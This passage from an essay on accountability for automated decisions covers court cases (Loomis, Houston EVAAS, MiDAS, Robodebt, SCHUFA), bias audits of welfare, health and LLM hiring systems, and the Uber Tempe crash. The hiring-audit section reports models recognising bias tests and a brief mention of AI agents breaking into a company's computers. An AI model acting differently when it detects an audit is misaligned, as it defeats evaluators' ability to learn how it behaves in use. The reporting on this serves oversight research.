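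In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the answers used to produce its scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, which included 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

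That deals with only part of his complaint. A defendant can check that the form lists the right number of arrests and still not know whether the twelfth counts as much as the first, or whether his age outweighs them all. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

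The court allowed judges to go on using COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a score must include written warnings that the method is secret, that no validation study had been done for Wisconsin, and that research has raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority defendants as high risk. These warnings give judges reason to be careful, but judges can't tell from them whether to adjust a particular defendant's score up or down, or by how much.

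It is hard to show that the secrecy harmed Loomis. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis did not argue that the other reasons were too weak to support it. But the judge was explaining his own decision after it had been challenged, and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

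### Ratings that the school district could not check

Houston's school district began using a statistical model called EVAAS to rate its teachers in the 2011–12 school year. The software company SAS owned the model and calculated the scores. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes three steps:

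1. SAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course.
2. It divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get an index.
3. It sorted the index into five ratings, from "well above" (2 or more) to "well below" (less than −2).

Suppose two teachers both have a raw score of −3, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.4. Their indexes are about −1.9 and −2.1, so the first is "below" and the second "well below", although their students did equally badly. The difference mattered because the district counted teachers at the bottom of the scale as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. It never came close to that target, but it removed 20% to 25% of them in each of three school years.

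The union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted another post before any formal hearing. Education Week (2017) reported that nine teachers joined the lawsuit, which the union had filed in 2014. It is unknown how many teachers the district rated wrongly, because nobody could check the ratings. SAS kept its code and equations from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher would have.

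Even known mistakes were hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's ratings. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind every other teacher's score to verify her own.

The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the samples had been destroyed. An earlier court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. By the same reasoning, the judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure proceed, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them dismissed. He did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, writing that the proper remedy for such a policy is to overturn it and leave the secrets intact.

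The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the claim that EVAAS was too poor a measure of teaching to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. By his reasoning, teachers were entitled to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but not to a measure that captured good teaching. The ruling left in place the system's built-in value judgment that an effective teacher is one whose students' test scores grow faster than average.

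The parties settled the case in October 2017, before trial, so no court found that any particular score was wrong. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

### When silence counted as fraud

In Michigan, the rules were so simple that a claimant could have followed them on paper. The state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013 to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", explained in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* how it worked:

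1. MiDAS flagged discrepancies between the wages that employers had paid and the claimant's reported eligibility.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If no reply arrived in time, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant denied any intent.
4. It demanded repayment along with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
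5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

Fraud differs from an honest mistake in intent, which MiDAS could not detect. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she said she never saw. Because she had not replied, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud. It charged her $7,095 for the benefits and a penalty of $28,380, four times as much. She was partly to blame for missing the notices, since she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

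The agency had written the rules itself, so no trade secret was involved. The one fact it withheld from claimants was that not replying to the new questionnaire would lead to a finding of fraud. An earlier version had warned them of this. CSG, a consulting company on the project, had recommended clearer wording and had advised having an examiner review the system's proposed decisions. It had also recommended removing some of the answers that led to a finding of innocence, and changing an office culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud.

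The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have people double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. Human review alone would not have been enough, because an examiner who must treat silence as fraud will reach the same conclusion as the software. The district court noted that agency staff sometimes made the findings themselves, but applied the same decision rules.

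The number of people the state wrongly accused is uncertain. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) refers to "thousands", while Bridge Michigan wrote that the system had automatically accused tens of thousands. The number of people covered by the settlement does not indicate the total, because a 2019 ruling limited the class to people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the state repaid the money it had taken but resisted paying further damages. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). This was more than eight years after the agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, a date it confirmed in *Unemployment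 Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

The later rulings also show how litigation can narrow the record. Cahoo's lawsuit began as a proposed class action alleging that the state had cut off benefits without a hearing. By 2023, only four agency claimants remained, and all had stopped receiving benefits before the fraud findings. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, as published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity because these four had received notices and could have appealed before the state took any money. The judges did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Read alone, that opinion gives a much milder picture of MiDAS than the earlier ones do.

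### Averaged incomes and full repayment

CSG had also recommended that Michigan spread a claimant's earnings evenly over time if neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. Australia based a national debt-collection scheme, Robodebt (2015 to 2019), on the same shortcut. The scheme compared annual income from tax records with the fortnightly income people had reported while on benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, it divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights.

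Suppose someone is unemployed and on benefits for 13 fortnights, then works for the next 13 and earns A$2,000 in each. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Robodebt would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing, and would demand money back. The arithmetic is correct and anyone can follow it, but the method is wrong because entitlement depends on what a person earned in each fortnight.

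In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a class settlement over Robodebt and found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised before the launch that income averaging did not comply with the law. Officials did not disclose this legal problem in the proposal that went to Cabinet.

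The scheme also shows how a record of harm can stay hidden. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to the higher division, which did publish its decisions. The department kept sending out debts for more than two years. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

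The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is the only one of the five in which the public record describes a system that learned from past cases. The tax administration used a risk model to select benefit applications for officials to check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and that this was discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who received a flagged file was not told why the model had chosen it.

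Most of the financial damage came afterwards, from officials' all-or-nothing reading of the law, which a parliamentary committee described in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). A family that had failed to pay or document even a small part of its own contribution to childcare costs could have to return the benefit for the whole year. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, many without learning what they had supposedly done wrong. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so for years an appeal offered little protection. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

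### How much of this was structural

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, offer a way of sorting such systems. They distinguish five types:

- Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote.
- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still read them. One example is a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a standard statistical formula with visible weights.
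- Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect.
- General-purpose systems, such as chatbots built on large language models, learn broad abilities first and are then adapted to a task, usually with an outside company in control of the model.
- Agentic systems act over many steps, so officials have to supervise them while they run as well as check the results.

This use of "black box" covers only structural opacity, so it excludes MiDAS, although the system was opaque to Cahoo. The table applies the distinction to the five cases.

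| System | How it reached a result | What stayed hidden, and from whom | What a readable version would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Undisclosed weighting of a defendant's data | The weights, from defendants and judges | Loomis could have disputed the weights, though perhaps not changed his sentence |
| EVAAS | Statistical model | Code, equations and data, from teachers and the district | Teachers could have found errors of calculation |
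| MiDAS | Hand-coded rules | The consequence of not replying, from claimants | Little, because the rules were already readable |
| Robodebt | Hand-coded averaging | Legal advice, from Cabinet and the public | Little, for the same reason |
| Dutch risk model | Learned from past applications | The reasons for a score, from parents and officials | Officials could have seen the use of nationality, but families would still have faced full repayment |

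None of the five clearly demonstrates structural opacity. An expert failed to reproduce EVAAS scores, but did not have the full code and equations. Because each score depended on all the others, checking them would have been laborious even after disclosure, but possible for someone with the data and the software. Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with four variables performed just as well as COMPAS, so COMPAS's predictions do not seem to have required a system too complex to read.

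The Dutch model is the hardest to classify. Investigators showed discrimination by establishing that nationality was one of its inputs. They did not need to work out how much nationality had contributed to a particular family's score, which is where structural opacity would matter.

These cases support Cofone's view that opacity is usually a choice, at least for government systems of the 2010s. In Michigan and Australia, an official with the authority to stop and ask whether the person had really lied or owed the money would also have helped much more than better explanations. Rystrøm and colleagues add that hand-coded rules can be less transparent than they look. Thousands of them may interact in ways nobody can track, and a rule that refuses benefits after six months of unemployment may disadvantage women on maternity leave without mentioning them.

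There are far fewer documented cases involving the types of system most likely to be structurally opaque. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot, built on outside models, that wrongly told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips. But none of the five cases involved a general-purpose or agentic system. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because cases can take years to resolve. Michigan's settlement came more than ten years after MiDAS began.

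### What European courts require

The Wisconsin court responded to secrecy with warnings. The Texas court let the teachers' challenge proceed, but the parties settled before a final judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union has instead required an explanation. Its two main rulings concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

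*SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023) concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied a number. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

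*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's.

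This standard is more practical than disclosing the code, and it requires much more than the list of inputs that satisfied the Wisconsin court. But the example of changed data leaves room for evasion. The lender from the first section could truthfully tell its applicant either that an income of 0.55 would have got her the loan or that a postcode value of 0.3 would have. Only the second statement reveals that the lender marked her down for her district, so the lender has a reason to prefer the first.

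A lender with a 300-unit network could produce either statement, and comply to that extent, without understanding its own system. If the model is structurally opaque, a regulator who inspects the weights may be unable to tell whether the statement describes the principles "actually applied".

### The AI Act and the American cases

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will extend the right to some decisions that people make with the help of AI. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation that made it to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it should matter most when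 an official or loan officer has made the final decision, which may put it outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions.

It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses that Article 86 covers and to 2 August 2028 for other systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. However, Article 86 is in a different chapter, which deals mainly with monitoring and market surveillance, and the European Commission's original Omnibus proposal did not postpone it. On that wording, the right formally began in August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system did not, so a lender could argue that the right did not yet apply to any system. December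 2027 is the safer date for an applicant to rely on.

The United States has no general equivalent, so people challenge automated decisions under older laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him and other applicants. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a software company could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue an age discrimination claim together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The age claim depends on a disparity in outcomes, so the applicants don't have to prove intent, which is the problem Bathaee describes, but they still need data on whom the software recommended and rejected.

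In the lawsuit over nH Predict, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025 but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The patients argue that their policies promised decisions by doctors and clinical staff, and that the company let the tool decide instead. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over internal documents, which could settle who made the decisions even if nobody ever explains how nH Predict produced its estimates.

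## Statistical audits of systems in use

A statistical audit examines many decisions at once, whereas courts mostly examine decisions that somebody has contested. An audit can therefore reveal harm that nobody could detect from a single case, and the auditor does not need to understand how the system works.

Auditors rely on two methods. One is to compare outcomes across groups, for example by checking whether the lender refuses applicants who would have repaid more often in one district than in others. The other is to change one attribute and resubmit the case, for example to see whether a different postcode alone turns the lender's refusal into an approval. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the second method to a 2004 experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered real job adverts with fictitious résumés under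 White-sounding or Black-sounding names. The résumés were matched on everything relevant to the job, so any gap in callbacks came from the name.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

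At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Counts of diagnoses miss illnesses that no doctor has recorded, but test results also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The disparity arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of the health system,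 and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

In an invented example, a model predicts a patient's cost next year as $1,000 plus 0.8 times last year's, and a programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,000. Ana and Beth have the same four illnesses, equally severe, but Beth lives two bus rides from the clinic and missed most of her appointments. Carol has three of those illnesses and lives near the clinic.

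| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Last year's cost | Predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | $9,000 | $8,200 | selected |
| Beth | 4 | $4,000 | $4,200 | not selected |
| Carol | 3 | $8,000 | $7,400 | selected |

Carol gets a place and Beth does not, although Beth is sicker. If Beth still can't get to the clinic next year, her care will cost about $4,200, and the model will look accurate. A model that predicted the number of illnesses would rank Ana and Beth equally, ahead of Carol.

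Obermeyer and colleagues tested this remedy by training three new models that differed only in their prediction target. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. The figure rose to 21.0% when the target was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and to 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained to predict chronic conditions was less effective at identifying expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained to predict total cost.

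The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation of the original algorithm. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The rise shows how far the original selection was from one based on equal illness, but no retrained model achieved the 46.5% share.

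Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

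The researchers found the bias because they had the scores, the target and separate evidence of how ill each patient was. Changing a patient's race and resubmitting the case would not have revealed it, because race was not an input. They write that without the training data, the target and the prediction method, outsiders "can only guess" at the mechanism. A small sample of such data may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that identified the less biased target from the records of 1,024 patients.

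### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

The health-care audit pointed to an obvious remedy because everyone agreed that the programme was for sick people, but the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, was harder to settle. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues at ProPublica (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of who reoffended within two years. They reported that the score was right about equally often for Black defendants (63%) and White defendants (59%), but that its errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

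Northpointe, in its *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants with the same rating reoffend at similar rates whatever their race. It also objected that counting medium scores as high risk inflated the false positives. The researchers Anthony Flores, Chris Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel found no predictive bias by race in the same data, according to the Crime and Justice Institute, where Bechtel worked. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the error rates at the centre of the dispute.

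Both sides could be right because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. Take two invented groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 20 reoffend. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend:

- In the first group, it flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 do not. It has therefore wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people who stayed out of trouble, or 40%.
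- In the second group, it flags 20 people, of whom 12 reoffend and 8 do not. It has wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 who stayed out of trouble, or 10%.

A judge would find the score equally reliable for both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a bad score in the first. In general, if p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, then:

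false positive rate = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If the score's positive predictive value (v) and true positive rate (t) are the same in both groups but the reoffending rate (p) differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the score produces no false positives or flags no reoffenders. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have changed this. Someone still has to make a value judgment about whether predictive parity or equal false positive rates matters more.

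The reoffending rates may also be misleading. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch a group. If officers arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, the label is distorted, much as cost was in the health-care algorithm. Tests of predictive parity can't detect this distortion because they use the same records to measure reoffending.

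### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for possible fraud, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 with the highest scores. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the trained model, along with training data that the city had disclosed by accident. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and added up the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions.

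Although the journalists had the model itself, they studied it mainly by changing its inputs. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the training data, one listing everyone as male and the other listing everyone as female, and scored both. The model put people in its high-risk group 1.25 times as often when they were listed as women as when they were listed as men. It did so about 2.2 times as often when their Dutch language skills were listed as poor rather than good, and more than five times as often when they had the profile of a migrant mother rather than a single Dutch man.

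In these tests, comparing groups also gave different results from changing a single attribute. In the original data, parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate. Making everyone a parent of one child lowered the figure to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tended to share. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the original data but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, because other characteristics partly hid gender's effect.

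Rotterdam withheld the records of who had committed fraud, so the journalists could not compare error rates. They did find a likely source of problems in the training data. Age was the model's most important input, and being young raised the score, but only 52 people in the data were under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

Amsterdam tried to do better. Its Smart Check model screened new welfare applications for investigation using 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or age. It was a readable model, of a type called an explainable boosting machine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and consulted outside experts. Lighthouse Reports later analysed its results, which for the first version looked like this:

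| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of blameless applicants it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict for the same reason as with COMPAS, which is that the underlying rates differ between the groups. The figures imply that investigators thought about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in the data warranted investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

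To reduce the gap, the city gave less weight in training to past cases where applicants with non-Western nationalities had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases where the applicants had Western nationalities. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap. But when the city used the model on live applications between June and August 2023, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model led to more investigations and was not much better than caseworkers at finding errors. The city shelved it that November.

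Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for investigation too low, which would explain the extra investigations, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Anyone could read how the model turned its 15 inputs into a score. That was not enough to predict the system's effects, because the pattern of errors also depended on who applied that summer and what investigators found, and the model included neither.

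The city's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the project on grounds that better error rates would not have addressed. It asked the city to stop, arguing that the project affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### Language models as recruiters

Auditors can test a language model on tens of thousands of invented applicants, which is enough to detect even small biases. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to decide whether to give applicants a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts and 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White.

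GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It treated about 94% of the pairs alike, favouring the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. A large field experiment with human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured White names. Several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

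Recruiters may also ask a model to rate applicants or rank them against each other. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared these formats using 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models scored job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests, including a 0.047-point advantage for Black names on the five-point hiring scale. An additional set of hiring rankings ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places.

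Being first on the list had an effect of 0.11 places, at least comparable to the largest demographic effect in the rankings. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an experiment with 210 résumés and four models, also found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model chose. No employer would deliberately choose candidates by their order, and a test that compared only names would miss this effect.

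Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can detect an audit. When the four candidates were identical except for their names, the models always tied them, and 89% of the time described the request, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. But the ties do not show how the models treat real applicants, whose qualifications always differ. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, the models identified it unprompted only 2% of the time. Auditors need this kind of disguise to learn how a hiring model behaves in use.

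Some audits find much larger effects. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job adverts for six models that anyone can download. Assertive wording lowered female candidates' scores, with an effect size of 0.309 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Coded exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores, with effect sizes of 0.646 to 0.758. However, a further experiment traced most of the effect to explicit labels stating a candidate's demographic group. Real résumés rarely include such labels, so these figures may overstate the bias in ordinary use.

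The choice of baseline can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. Adding a name, whether male or female, lowered one model's score for an underqualified candidate and raised another model's score for a well-qualified one. An audit comparing only male and female names could have missed both effects.

### What an outside audit can miss

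An auditor who finds a difference may still not know the reason for it. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the later stages of training reversed the bias in hiring models, which is plausible given the release dates. But those models also differed in their data, size and design, and their yes-or-no answers cannot separate these causes. Researchers try to separate them in experiments that compare a hiring model's stated reasons with the internal causes of its decisions. *PopResume* (2026) estimates how much of a hiring gap comes through job-related qualifications and how much through demographic proxies, which is a narrower question. The distinction matters in court because a gap that comes through job-related qualifications may be lawful, but somebody still has to decide which qualifications the job requires.

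Auditors also find only the patterns they test for. For example, an audit that changes only names will miss a penalty for dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions, and other work in which résumés revealed applicants' demographic identity even after researchers had removed identifying details. In Rotterdam, the journalists could not test every combination of 315 inputs, so they built their profiles from single-input results and interviews with welfare recipients. They could easily have missed a harmful combination that none of the recipients they interviewed had.

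Models that perform equally well in tests can still behave differently in use. In a 2020 paper, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification, because the training data and the usual tests do not determine which of many possible models a developer gets. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance varied much more on harder tests, such as eye scans from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The lender's networks A and B, which agree on every past applicant, have the same problem.

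In Amsterdam, a reweighted model that had done well in a test treated applicants unfairly in a pilot a year later. This reversal looks similar but may have a different cause. The city used the same model both times, so a change in the applicants or in how investigators judged them could explain the reversal without any hidden difference between models.

The health-care audit is still strong evidence that part of the black-box problem can be solved. It found a serious value judgment built into the model and showed how to correct most of the resulting bias without interpreting the model's internal calculations. The same approach should work wherever the harm comes from a target, label or threshold that people chose, if auditors can get the data. That is often difficult, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give Lighthouse Reports so much access, but disclosure can remove this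 obstacle.

The evidence is weaker for values that nobody chose and that arise from how a model generalises. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of a given size for certain names in certain tasks, but an employer cannot infer from this that the model is fair in general. Retraining can also make a result out of date, and Rotterdam retrained its model every year. Both methods need many comparable decisions. A hiring model can produce thousands in an afternoon, but an agent that spends a day on one task may never face quite the same situation twice.

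## Incident reports on autonomous agents

When an agent causes harm, investigators must work backwards from the surviving records. Investigators used a self-driving test car's logs to trace its killing of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 to a few design decisions that anyone can understand. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into a company's computers. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning but were still unsure what many of the agents were looking for.

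### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit and killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software handled anything it detected:

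1. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. It gave most objects a goal. For example, it would generally assume that a vehicle in a traffic lane was going to continue along that lane.
3. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions.
4. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions.

The software treated "other" objects as stationary. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

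| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
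| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

By rough calculation, Uber's car was about 110 metres from the woman when it first detected her, and it could have stopped in about 40 metres without exceeding the software's own limits on braking. The software detected her in time but did not predict where she was going, because it lost her earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her. If an object is 6 metres to the left of a car's path and a second later is 4.5 metres away, it is moving towards the path at 1.5 metres a second and will be in front of the car in another three seconds. The second position alone is not enough to calculate whether the object is moving.

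At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, defined as a situation that called for very hard braking. It then held off braking for one second, while the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber intended this pause to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. Uber told investigators it added the pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if harder braking would have softened the impact.

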